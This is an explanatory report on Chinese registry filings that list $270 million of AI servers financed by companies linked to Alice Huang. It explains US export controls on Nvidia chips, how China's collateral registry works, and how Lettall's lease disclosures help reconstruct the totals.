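# The $270 million in AI servers listed in China by companies linked to Alice Huang

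## The people, the companies and the US chip rules

Reuters reported on 25 November 2026 that companies linked to the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang had raised financing in China against AI computing equipment valued at $270 million. *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) draws on filings in a Chinese central-bank registry that cover up to 764 AI servers and modules, with much of the hardware recorded at one data centre in Shanghai. The filings do not establish that the machines held chips that US rules barred from China, or show how or when the equipment got there.

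Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, worked in Chinese finance, including at HSBC's private bank in Hong Kong and at CITIC Securities, according to Associated Press' *Alice Huang, who reportedly had an affair with Nvidia CEO* (2026). In 2023 she took control of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres filled with chips made by the US company Nvidia. Megaspeed's legal entity began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, and took its present name in March 2023. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) dates Megaspeed's founding to 2023 and adds that it won Nvidia's approval within four days and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Alice Huang became widely known in November 2026 because of press reports about her relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's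 chief executive. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November and reinstated him eleven days later. Its board said it was confident, based on input from senior US officials, that his return posed no national security risk.

Accounts differ on when Huang left Megaspeed. By November 2023 Singapore's corporate records no longer listed her as a director, and her shares had passed to a local businessman, Tan Yong Pong. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, which implies that she kept some role after giving up her shares. In May 2026 Culper Research quoted a Megaspeed employee who called her "actually still our boss". Culper is a short seller, a firm that profits when a share price falls, so it had a financial motive to publish the quote.

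Huang also faces a separate espionage allegation. According to Associated Press, The New York Times reported that top US policymakers had received a memo about intelligence that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, had allegedly recruited her to push Nvidia towards giving China easier access to its best chips. A later New York Times article, published in The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), reported more narrowly that US intelligence officials had determined that she had provided information to the ministry. China's Foreign Ministry calls the allegation of spying unsubstantiated. Reporters from Associated Press and The New York Times tried to reach Huang but could not.

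Jensen Huang said in prepared remarks to Congress on 1 December that he "did not believe" Alice Huang was a spy, according to *Nvidia CEO says he 'did not believe' Alice Huang was Chinese spy* (Revell, 2026). In a 12-hour closed-door interview, he told lawmakers that he does not believe he gave her sensitive information about Nvidia and that, as far as he knows, Megaspeed did not divert AI chips to China. *Didn't believe Alice was a spy* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that he repeatedly said he did not know or did not recall when lawmakers asked about the extent of his contact with her. It also reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said Jensen Huang's national security credibility had "taken a serious hit". Jensen Huang's answers describe what he believed and knew, and fall short of denying that anything happened. Knowing whether Alice Huang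 was a spy would not establish which chips were in the servers in Shanghai.

### Servers, modules and the measure of a chip

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but they also work well for training AI models, which consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. An AI server is a computer built around several GPUs, typically eight, with fast links between them so they can work on one model together.

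The filings call some of the listed equipment "modules", which may mean boards of processors or whole machines. Multiplying 764 by eight therefore doesn't reliably give the number of chips. The ambiguity matters less in law, because US export rules cover both the controlled chips and the computers that contain them.

Those rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS judges AI chips mainly by a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

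TPP = operations per second, in trillions × the bit length of the numbers in each operation

TPP includes the bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the score would otherwise depend on the manufacturer's choice of number format. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the product is the same. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high that relies on skipping zeros in the data, but TPP excludes that speedup. The main threshold for a licence is 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that, while the older A100's is just above it, at 312 × 16, or about 5,000.

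### Which Nvidia chips could go to China, and when

The first version of the control, which BIS released on 7 October 2022, applied only to chips that reached both the 4,800 figure and a limit on the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links but almost the same processing power, and sold them in China without a licence. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by dropping the link-speed test. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,400 kept it under the new limits. The US government later imposed a licence requirement on that chip as well.

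| Chip | Approximate TPP | What changed, and when | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | 5,000 and 15,800 | Licence required since 2022, first by government letter to Nvidia in August, then under the October rule | Licence required |
| A800, H800 | 5,000 and 15,800 | Sold to China without a licence until the October 2023 rule | Licence required |
| H20 | 2,400 | Sold without a licence until April 2025; Nvidia said in July 2025 that Washington would grant licences | Licence required |
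| H200 | 15,800 | Licence required from launch, with denial the default; President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales | Licence required, with case-by-case review since 15 January 2026 |
| Blackwell (for example, the B200) | 36,000 | Licence required from launch | Not authorised for China |

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms for selling it to China. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. To qualify, an exporter must certify that US customers will face no delays as a result and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers receive. The Chinese recipient must screen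 its own users, including those who connect remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The exporter still needs a licence for each sale.

The H100's status is less clear. The New York Times article in The Straits Times treats the H200, but not the H100, as legal to export to China. The rule is written more broadly than that. Its summary covers the H200, equivalent chips and "less advanced chips" that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the H100 meets both numerical limits. An exporter could apparently apply to ship H100s on the same terms, though the newspaper may well be right about what Washington has approved in practice. The A800, H800 and H20 fit the terms badly, because Nvidia made them for China and the volume cap depends on US sales. Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify.

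The easier review in the January 2026 rule applies only to exports from the United States, a limit directly relevant to the Alice Huang case. A company that wants to send an H200 on to China from a third country such as Singapore still faces a presumption of denial.

### Why the date of export matters

A chip's model name is rarely enough to establish whether it is in China lawfully, because the licence rules have changed over time. A distributor could lawfully ship a server with H800 chips to a Shanghai data centre without a licence in June 2023, but needed one to ship an identical server in June 2024. Inspecting the two machines would not show which shipment, if either, was unlawful. An H200 shipment that broke the rules in 2024 might have qualified for a licence in 2026, but the later change of policy does not excuse the earlier shipment.

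This affects how much a financing record can prove. If a 2024 filing lists a server that was already in China, it shows that the server had arrived by then, but not when. For an H200, this is enough to show that the shipment came before the December 2025 decision and so needed a licence that BIS would ordinarily have refused. For an H800, the filing doesn't show whether the server arrived lawfully, because it could have done so in the first half of 2023. The date hardly matters for an H100, since the licence requirement is about as old as the chip, and it doesn't matter at all for a Blackwell chip.

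US rules also cover in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within the same foreign country. A chip that entered China lawfully can therefore still need a licence when it later changes hands there, so the date of that transfer can matter as well as the export date.

### Diversion, and renting chips abroad

Diversion means moving controlled goods to a destination, user or use that US export rules do not permit. In a typical case, a seller would lawfully supply servers without a licence to a company in Southeast Asia for a local data centre. The company would then ship them to Shanghai without the licence required for that export. That shipment breaks the rules, but the manufacturer may not have broken any, depending on what it knew. Jensen Huang defended Nvidia on similar grounds in his opening statement to Congress, saying that the company had complied with export controls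 and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China.

When a Chinese company rents servers, the hardware stays abroad, in Malaysia for example, and the company pays to use it over the internet. For years, US export controls did not cover this. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that BIS took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014.

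The rules already limited who could own the servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that, since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receiving them is in another country. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not freely buy H100s, but it could rent them from an owner that was not Chinese. A Singapore company could lawfully rent servers to Chinese customers, provided that its own headquarters and ultimate parent were outside China and the servers stayed where they were.

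BIS narrowed this gap with an interim final rule, filed on 16 November 2026, that took effect on 19 November, a week before the Reuters report. The rule's stated aim is to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

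According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading its machines across several sites. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later rents more than the limit to Chinese companies, whether or not it was a party to the original sale.

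Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt. The bureau will review applications case by case.

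The same rule also requires exporters to get a licence to ship chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in those countries higher than normal. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions in the rule "significant but contestable", namely those about the legal status of data centres that had already served Chinese companies remotely. That argument could matter a good deal for Megaspeed's business outside China, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. But the argument has little bearing on equipment in Shanghai, because a company that rents computing power abroad has no reason to register the servers as security for its own financing in China, and the old freedom to rent never allowed anyone to bring a restricted chip into the country.

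## How China's registry of financed equipment works

In the Reuters report, "listing" a server means recording it as security for financing, not offering it for sale. A company that rents out AI servers has to pay for them long before its customers cover the cost, and it may own little else that a lender would accept as security, so it raises the money against the servers. The lender then records its claim where other lenders can find it.

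Reuters describes its source as a central-bank credit registry that tracks equipment used to secure loans and other financing. We can infer that this is almost certainly the unified registration system run by the Credit Reference Center of the People's Bank of China. The State Council, China's cabinet, made that system the national register for both equipment pledges and finance leases from 1 January 2021 in its *国务院关于实施动产和权利担保统一登记的决定* (2020). Pilot programmes had already run in Beijing, Shanghai, Chongqing and Guangzhou, as Chen reported in *New system to improve SME lending* (2021). The public can search the system, so journalists could have read the filings without a leak.

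The registry had 152,000 registered users, including banks and leasing companies, by the end of June 2025, according to China Daily. In the port city of Ningbo alone, financial institutions had made 442,000 filings and 539,000 searches by the end of October 2026, the local news site 中国宁波网 reported in *三张“信用网”盘活“沉睡资产” 宁波中小企业融资迎利好* (2026). A filing is routine and does not suggest that anything is wrong with the equipment.

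### Leases and pledges

In a finance lease, a company usually chooses the equipment and the supplier. A leasing firm then buys and owns the equipment and lets the company use it. The company pays rent until it has covered the price plus interest, and then typically takes ownership for a token sum. If the contract doesn't specify who gets the equipment at the end, China's Civil Code leaves it with the leasing firm. If the company stops paying and ignores a demand for payment, the leasing firm can either claim all the remaining rent at once or end the contract and take the equipment back.

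In a common variant called sale and leaseback, the company sells machines it already owns to the leasing firm for cash and immediately rents them back. The servers stay in their racks and may have been running for months or years before the lease began.

With a pledge, the borrower still owns the equipment and keeps using it. Chinese law calls this a mortgage and reserves "pledge" for property the creditor holds. If the borrower defaults, the bank cannot simply keep the machines. It must agree with the borrower on a sale or a valuation, or ask a court to sell them. The bank recovers its debt from the proceeds, and any surplus goes back to the borrower.

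Who owned the hardware therefore depends on the type of deal. Reuters reports leases to Century Litong, a Chinese server-rental company, and in a finance lease the leasing firm legally owns the servers. Wuhu Century Longteng, a data-centre company that pledged modules to Ping An Bank, would ordinarily have owned them.

### Why lenders register

A pledge over equipment takes effect when the contract does, even if it isn't registered. But under Article 403 of the Civil Code, a lender cannot enforce an unregistered pledge against a third party who acquired an interest in the same equipment in good faith. Good faith roughly means that the third party neither knew of the pledge nor should have known. Article 745 applies the same rule to a leasing firm's ownership.

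Leased servers sit in the rental company's data centre and look like its property. The company could sell them or borrow against them a second time, and without a registration the buyer or new lender would have no easy way to discover that the leasing firm owns them. Once the leasing firm has registered, a new lender can search the registry before it lends, and one that doesn't search will struggle to argue that it acted in good faith.

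Registration also decides who gets paid first. Suppose one bank signs a pledge on 1 March and files it on 20 March, while a second signs on 5 March and files on 10 March. Under Article 414, the second bank is paid first because it filed first. Both rank ahead of a lender that never filed.

An exception in Article 416 lets a lender that financed the purchase of equipment outrank the buyer's other secured lenders, even those that filed earlier, if it registers within ten days of delivery. China's Supreme People's Court has extended this protection to leasing firms. A firm that leases out newly bought servers has good reason to file soon after they arrive, so the filing date may show roughly when they were delivered. In a sale and leaseback, the filing date is a poor guide to delivery.

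### What a filing contains, and who checks it

The People's Bank of China's *动产和权利担保统一登记办法* (2021), which governs the registry, makes the lender responsible for filing. For this purpose, a leasing firm counts as a lender and the company using the equipment counts as a borrower. The lender must agree the contents with the borrower beforehand, and may appoint someone else to submit them. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) attributes the details of one pledge in the Shanghai case to "filings from the lender", which fits the rule that lenders are responsible for filing.

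Every filing must identify both parties, describe the property and state how long the registration will last. For a company, the lender gives the registered name, address, legal representative and identifying codes. The parties can also agree to include the size of the debt or a ban on transferring the property. A general description is enough if it "reasonably identifies" the property, and the measures don't require a manufacturer, a model or a country of origin.

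Descriptions in filings can be very general. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* covers a different Chinese company, which sent redacted invoices to a credit agency when it offered AI servers as collateral. Most of the documents described the servers only in generic terms, but Bloomberg found two invoices that were more specific. The level of detail about the hardware in a filing depends heavily on what the lender chose to write or attach.

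The Credit Reference Center does not check whether the information in a filing is true. The measures bar it from approving filings in advance and say that it conducts no substantive review. The system supplies only the time of submission and a registration number, so the filing date is the most dependable part of an entry. The lender and borrower are responsible for the rest of the information.

A registration lasts between one month and 30 years, depending on the term of the debt, and the lender can extend it. The lender must correct errors and record changes. If the borrower changes its name, the lender has four months to update the entry. The lender must cancel the registration within ten working days after the borrower repays the debt or the lender gives up its claim, and it is liable for any harm from a delay. A borrower who thinks an entry is wrong can ask the lender to fix it and,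 if the lender refuses, can file an objection. The center removes the objection unless the borrower goes to court or arbitration within 30 days and files proof that the case has been accepted.

Anyone can open an account and search the registry, but a search for a company's filings requires its exact registered name. A reporter cannot use this search to find every server with a particular chip or all the equipment at one data centre. The resulting total covers only the companies the reporter knew to search for, so it can miss equipment that other companies in the same group financed.

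Searches also return only entries currently on display, according to the People's Bank of China's FAQ, *动产和权利担保统一登记常见问题*. The center moves cancelled and expired entries to offline storage and keeps them there for 15 years. If a search in November 2026 still returned a filing from 2024, the lender had not cancelled it and its term had not run out.

### An invented lease of 128 servers

Suppose that in September 2023 a server-rental company in Shanghai buys 128 eight-processor servers from a distributor for 2.6 million yuan each, or about 333 million yuan in all. Eight months later it needs cash for its next purchase, so it sells the servers to a leasing firm for 320 million yuan and rents them back for three years. At an annual interest rate of 6%, the rent is about 9.7 million yuan a month. The leasing firm looks at the invoices, searches the registry under the rental company's name, finds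 no earlier claim and files its own.

| What happens | What the public entry contains |
|---|---|
| September 2023: the distributor delivers the servers | Nothing about the distributor or the delivery |
| May 2024: the leasing firm pays 320 million yuan | The names of the leasing firm and the rental company, and the amount if they agreed to include it |
| 10 June 2024: the leasing firm files | The time and registration number, plus the leasing firm's description: "128 AI servers, eight processors each", at a Shanghai address |
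| December 2024: the rental company moves 40 servers to another city | Still the Shanghai address, unless the leasing firm amends the entry |

The entry establishes only that on 10 June 2024 a leasing firm claimed an interest in equipment it described as 128 servers in Shanghai. It is also reasonable evidence that the servers existed, because a firm that pays 320 million yuan for machines will normally make sure they are there. It isn't proof, since the rental company could have shown the inspector fewer machines, or different ones, and nobody at the registry would have noticed.

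The chip model is still unknown, since servers with eight processors may contain H100s, H800s or Chinese-made chips. The route into China and the date of import are also unknown. For an H800, the import date determines whether the shipment needed a US licence.

The lender's own files may hold much better evidence. In their official guidance on this kind of lending, *中国银保监会 中国人民银行关于推动动产和权利融资业务健康发展的指导意见*, the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission and the People's Bank of China tell banks to check the value of collateral against purchase contracts, invoices, customs declarations and market prices. An invoice could identify the seller and the model, and a customs declaration could show when the equipment entered China and from where. But the registration measures don't require lenders to include these documents in the public entry.

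### How one server can appear twice

By March 2026 the rental company in the example has paid 21 months of rent and still owes about 140 million yuan. It borrows 150 million yuan from a bank, pays off the lease, regains ownership of the servers and pledges them to the bank, which values them at 200 million yuan and makes its own filing. Adding the two filings together gives 256 servers worth 520 million yuan, but both filings cover the same 128 servers.

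The risk of this mistake depends partly on how someone gathers the records. A search in May 2026 should return only the bank's entry, because the leasing firm should have cancelled its older entry by then. A collection of filings saved since 2024 would contain both. The search would also return two entries if the leasing firm was late in cancelling, or if the rental company had kept the lease and a second lender had taken a lower-ranking claim on the same machines.

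Amendments can also lead to double counting. If the leasing firm adds 32 servers to its original entry of 128, the addition counts as a new registration under the measures, so the firm's priority over those 32 dates only from the amendment. If the amended entry lists all 160 servers, someone who adds it to the original entry will count 288.

A leasing firm may also borrow against the rent it expects to receive. 中国宁波网 describes a bank that gave one leasing company a 240-million-yuan credit line on that basis. Such a loan can produce another filing connected with the same equipment, which would appear under the leasing company's name because it is now the borrower.

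China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) cautions that the values in the Alice Huang filings "do not necessarily represent new spending or separate purchases". Reuters counts "up to" 764 servers and modules, which is best read as a ceiling on the equipment in those filings. Serial numbers can show that two filings list the same equipment, if both filings include them.

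### Why lenders still try to be accurate

The descriptions have some value even without official checks, because a lender that gets them wrong can lose money. Under the measures, lenders should verify that the collateral is genuine and search for earlier claims on it. If a description is too vague to identify the property, or the borrower's name is wrong, the parties bear the legal consequences. The lender could lose its priority over other creditors when the borrower has run out of money. Anyone who harms others by filing false materials is also liable.

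These pressures make some details more reliable than others. A lender needs to know how many machines there are and how to tell them from other servers in the building, so it wants the quantity and any serial numbers to be right. It also cares about the value, but the borrower gains from a high figure, so a price agreed between the two is weaker evidence of what the machines would sell for. The lender has much less need to name the processor, because a serial number is more useful if it ever has to find and sell the machines. According to The Straits Times, the filings that The New York Times examined pair serial numbers with phrases such as "AI high-performance servers" and never mention Nvidia.

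## What the filings list

Reuters examined dozens of registry filings, which cover the 764 servers and modules valued at $270 million and another $31 million of equipment for connecting servers into large networks. Two companies appear to account for all 764: Century Litong, a server-rental company that took out five leases in 2024, and Wuhu Century Longteng, which took out a bank loan in 2026. Reuters gives some details of the five leases only as a group, and its account of the individual deals has many gaps.

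| Transaction | Date | Company | Financier | Quantity | Value | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five leases, taken together | May to December 2024 | Century Litong | Not given for the group | Up to 512 servers | 1.42 billion yuan (about $200 million), as declared | Yangtze River Delta centre for four; not given for the fifth |
| Deal for eight-processor servers | Not given | Century Litong (implied) | Not given | 128 servers | Up to $450,000 each | Yangtze River Delta centre |
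| Deal financed by AVIC | Not given | Century Litong | An arm of AVIC, not named | 128 servers | $57 million | Not given |
| Pledge | April 2026 | Wuhu Century Longteng | Ping An Bank | 252 modules | $70 million loan; value of the modules not given | Not stated in the documents |
| Networking inventory | Not given | Not given | Not given | More than 10,000 ConnectX-7 cards and 730 BlueField-3 units | Not given; possibly the $31 million | Yangtze River Delta centre |

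The two deals for 128 servers almost certainly belong to the five leases, so adding them to the 512 would count the same machines twice.

### Century Litong's five leases

The declared value of the five leases averages about 2.8 million yuan ($390,000) per server. The two deals that Reuters describes individually were more expensive per server.

One deal covered 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, or 1,024 chips in total. The filing lists their computing speed as "989 PFLOPs", which offers a clue to the chip model. At up to $450,000 each, the servers were worth at most $57.6 million. The other deal covered 128 servers worth $57 million, or about $445,000 each. An arm of AVIC, the Chinese state aviation and defence group, financed these servers and leased them to Century Litong. AVIC's financing isn't evidence that anyone used the servers for military purposes.

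If both deals are among the five leases, the other three covered up to 256 servers worth about $85 million, or roughly $330,000 per server. That is a quarter less than in the two larger deals. The cheaper servers may have held different chips, prices may have fallen during 2024, or the leases may have differed in whether they included extras such as cables and switches.

### What Century Litong's parent disclosed

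Century Litong belongs to Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, a manufacturer of metal parts for televisions that moved into AI computing in 2023. Lettall's shares trade in Shanghai, so it has to disclose large guarantees and answer questions from the stock exchange about its accounts. Its disclosures fill several gaps in the Reuters account.

In May 2025 the exchange asked Lettall (利通电子) to explain the sudden growth of its computing business. Lettall's reply, *关于上海证券交易所对公司2024年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2025), lists five finance leases for AI servers between May and December 2024. They match the leases in the Reuters report in number and dates, and roughly in value, so they are very probably the same ones. The table combines this reply with Lettall's announcements of its guarantees.

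| Leasing firm | Servers arrived | Lease signed | Length of lease | Contract amount, million yuan | Lettall's guarantee, million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanman Equipment Leasing (Shanghai) | May 2024 | April 2024 | 38 months | 360.9 | 407.0 |
| Suyin Financial Leasing | May 2024 | June 2024 | 36 months | 361.8 | 408.9 |
| Jiangnan Financial Leasing | June 2024 | July 2024 | 40 months | 164.0 | 185.4 |
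| Chongqing Xinyu Financial Leasing | September 2024 | November 2024 | Until January 2028 | 299.8 | 338.8 (calculated) |
| Bangyin Financial Leasing | September 2024 | December 2024 | 36 months | 150.0 | 169.5 |
| Total | | | | 1,336.6 | 1,509.6 |

The amount of the Chongqing Xinyu guarantee is calculated from Lettall's running totals. Lettall announced total guarantees for Century Litong of 1,001.26 million yuan on 10 July 2024 and 1,509.59 million on 20 December 2024, the latter including 169.5 million for Bangyin. Subtracting the July total and the Bangyin guarantee from the December total leaves 338.83 million yuan for the lease signed in between.

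The guarantees are about 13% larger than the contract amounts, and China's value-added tax on equipment leases is 13%. Adding 13% to the Chongqing Xinyu contract amount also gives 338.83 million yuan. The contract amounts therefore appear to exclude tax and the guarantees to include it.

The 1.42 billion yuan Reuters reported falls between the two totals in the table. The figures need not match exactly, because the value a leasing firm declares for a server can differ from the rent it will collect, which includes interest.

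AVIC does not appear in Lettall's disclosures. At Reuters' rate of about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, the Lanman guarantee is $57.3 million, close to the $57 million in the AVIC deal. The Suyin guarantee is $57.6 million, or $450,000 for each of 128 servers, which fits the deal for eight-processor servers. This suggests that Lanman is the AVIC arm, but the two amounts are so close that Suyin could easily be the AVIC arm instead.

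Neither Reuters nor Lettall gives the number of servers in every lease. One possible split is 128 each for Lanman, Suyin and Chongqing Xinyu, and 64 each for Jiangnan and Bangyin, which adds up to 512. With that split, the guaranteed amount per server would be about 3.2 million yuan for the two leases whose servers arrived in May, 2.9 million for the June arrivals and 2.65 million for both sets of September arrivals. The split is only a guess based on the amounts, but it would explain why the average per server is lower for all five leases than for the two deals Reuters describes.

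### How the servers reached the leasing firms

Century Litong had to pay its supplier in advance to reserve servers, usually 30% to 50% of the price. After the servers arrived, it bought some with its own money and brought in leasing firms to finance the rest. Century Litong, the supplier and the leasing firm signed a purchase contract, and the leasing firm bought the machines and leased them to Century Litong, with an option to buy them cheaply at the end of the lease. In November and December 2024, leasing firms paid the supplier for servers that Century Litong had already partly paid for, and the supplier returned 447 million yuan to Century Litong.

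These were therefore leases of newly delivered machines, not sales and leasebacks of servers that Century Litong had owned for years. According to Lettall, the leasing contracts were generally signed after the company had installed and tested the equipment. The contracts were signed one to three months after the servers arrived, except for the Lanman lease, which was signed a month before they arrived.

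Lettall's account shows that Century Litong received the servers between May and September 2024, well after the October 2023 rule that extended US licence requirements to the A800 and H800. But neither that account nor the registry filings show when the servers entered China. The supplier could have imported them for the order or bought them from someone who already had them in the country.

Lettall identifies the supplier only as "Company 6", a business registered on 28 December 2023. The stock exchange answer doesn't include the models of the leased servers or where Company 6 obtained them. Company 6 was founded too late to have imported the servers itself before the October 2023 rule, but it could have bought older stock from another importer.

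The answer is also better evidence than the registry that the equipment existed. Lettall's auditor counted the computing assets on site and reported that they were in good condition. The company told the exchange that customers had begun paying for the computing power. One of them, "Company 3", paid 118 million yuan for computing services between July and December 2024.

Lettall's table of leased assets appears to list Company 3, which builds and runs data centres, as the user of the servers from Lanman, Suyin and Jiangnan, and "Company 1", an information services business, as the user of those from Chongqing Xinyu and Bangyin. Lettall withholds both companies' names, citing a confidentiality clause in its main customer contracts. If Lettall breaks the clause, the customer can cancel and claim 20% of the order's value. As a data-centre operator, Company 3 may have passed the computing power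 on to its own customers.

The five leases cover only part of Century Litong's equipment. By the end of 2024, Lettall's computing business had bought equipment that originally cost 683 million yuan. When a company buys a server with its own cash, there is no lender to record it in the registry. Century Litong also rented servers from Hangjin Cloud, a subsidiary of a state-owned listed company, under a contract worth 306 million yuan. Lettall classes that deal as an operating lease, an ordinary rental in which the user doesn't effectively pay for the whole machine. That may be why it is not among the five leases in the Reuters report.

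### Lettall's guarantees

Lettall guaranteed all five leases with what Chinese law calls joint and several liability. If Century Litong misses a payment, the leasing firm can demand the money from Lettall without first trying to recover it from Century Litong. According to Lettall's announcement of 18 May 2024, the Lanman guarantee covers the rent, late interest, damages, the price of buying the servers at the end of the lease, and legal costs. The Suyin guarantee has similarly broad terms, according to Lettall's announcement of 28 June 2024.

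The leasing firms had good reason to ask for this protection. Century Litong was founded only in June 2023 and was borrowing heavily. Between March 2024 and the end of that year, its assets grew from 944 million yuan to 2.55 billion, while its liabilities rose from 45% of assets to 77%. If AI servers lost value quickly, repossessing them might not have covered the unpaid rent.

The Lanman guarantee alone equalled about a quarter of Lettall's net assets, and by December 2024 Lettall's guarantees totalled 92% of its net assets. Shareholders had raised the ceiling on guarantees from 1.5 billion to 3 billion yuan in August. Lettall's guarantee plan of April 2025 set a ceiling of 2.5 billion yuan for the following year, about one and a half times its net assets.

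A listed company had thus guaranteed the leases for an amount close to its entire net worth, which makes them hard to dismiss as paper entries. But the guarantees don't specify the processors in the servers, and Lettall could owe the same sums whether or not exporting the machines required a US licence.

### The Wuhu pledge

In April 2026, more than a year after the last of the five leases, Wuhu Century Longteng pledged 252 AI computing modules to Ping An Bank as security for a $70 million loan. Wuhu is a city in Anhui province, about 300 kilometres inland from Shanghai. China Money Network's summary of the Reuters investigation describes a large data centre that the corporate network developed there, but the documents do not give the modules' location.

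Much less has been published about this deal than about the leases. Reuters reports no chip count, computing power or declared value for the modules, and Lettall's guarantee announcements cover Century Litong but not the Wuhu company.

The loan averages about $278,000 per module. The modules were probably worth more than that, because banks usually lend less than the value of their security. The actual ratio is unknown, but if Ping An had lent 70% of the modules' value, for example, they would have been worth $100 million, or about $397,000 each, which is very close to the average for Century Litong's servers.

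### How the $270 million adds up

Reuters doesn't publish the calculation behind its headline figures. They can, however, be reconstructed from the two companies' deals:

512 servers + 252 modules = 764 servers and modules

$200 million + $70 million = $270 million

Both sums match exactly, so this is very likely how the totals came about. If so, the second sum adds the declared value of the servers, $200 million, to what Reuters gives as the size of a loan, $70 million. The modules may well have been worth more than the loan. With the invented 70% ratio above, all the equipment would be worth $300 million. The Ping An filing may also declare a value of $70 million for the modules, and the loan may happen to be the same size. The total would then consist only of declared values.

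The total also depends on the exchange rate. Reuters converts 1.42 billion yuan into $200 million, which is close to the rate in 2024, when Century Litong signed the leases. AsiaOne's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $349m in AI servers in China, records show* (2026), the same report in Singapore dollars, converts 1.42 billion yuan into S$275 million and US$270 million into S$349 million. By those conversions, the leases come to about US$213 million, which would raise the headline total to US$283 million for the same servers.

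The $270 million is also not the amount the companies raised. Lettall reported owing leasing companies 1.126 billion yuan (about $160 million at the Reuters rate) at the end of 2024, at interest rates between 3.2% and 4.82%. The leased servers had a declared value of $200 million. The difference is partly due to rent that Century Litong had already paid by then.

Reuters doesn't explain why it writes "up to" 764, but the obvious risk is that some servers were counted twice. Lettall's disclosures make this less likely for the 512 servers. Lettall signed separate guarantees with two different leasing firms for the Lanman and Suyin leases, although the amounts are almost identical and the servers arrived in the same month. The Wuhu modules are also unlikely to be some of these servers under another name. The shortest leases run until the middle of 2027, so the leasing firms should still have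 owned the Century Litong servers when Wuhu Century Longteng pledged its modules.

If the Wuhu modules are boards of processors and not whole machines, however, the number of complete servers is lower than 764.

### The networking equipment

A separate inventory lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards and 730 BlueField-3 units at the Shanghai centre. When hundreds of servers train a large AI model together, they exchange results constantly, and a slow connection would leave their processors idle. A ConnectX-7 is a network card that can move up to 400 gigabits of data a second in and out of a server. A BlueField-3 does a similar job but has its own processors, which handle tasks such as storage and security so that the server's main processors don't have to.

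Reuters reports $31 million of networking equipment but doesn't say whether that is the value of this inventory. If it is, the items average a little under $2,900 each, which is plausible for this kind of hardware.

A common design for an eight-processor server has one fast network card per processor, so 10,000 cards would be enough for about 1,250 servers, more than twice the 512 in the leases. The same design often includes one or two BlueField-3 units per server, so 730 of those would be enough for 365 to 730 servers. The inventory is good evidence that someone was equipping a large cluster at the site, but it isn't a reliable count of the servers because it may include spares, or cards for servers that Century Litong bought outright or that belonged to other companies.

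The Nvidia network cards do not show which processors the servers used, because the cards also work in machines with other companies' chips.

### The Shanghai data centre and Tencent

Four of the five Century Litong filings list the equipment at the Yangtze River Delta AI supercomputing centre, a $6.3 billion complex in Shanghai's Songjiang district. Lettall's answer to the stock exchange appears to place the servers from all five leases there, along with those from Hangjin Cloud, so the fifth filing may have omitted the address or given a different one. Lettall had already named the centre in 2023 as a location for Century Litong's server-rental business. Even if all the leased servers were there, their declared value would equal about 3% of the $6.3 billion.

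The developer is Century Huatong, a Chinese gaming company in which the technology group Tencent holds roughly 10%. In 2020 Tencent and the Songjiang district government announced a strategic partnership to develop the centre. In July 2025 Lettall gave the servers' location as the "Tencent Yangtze River Delta" AI computing centre and industrial park.

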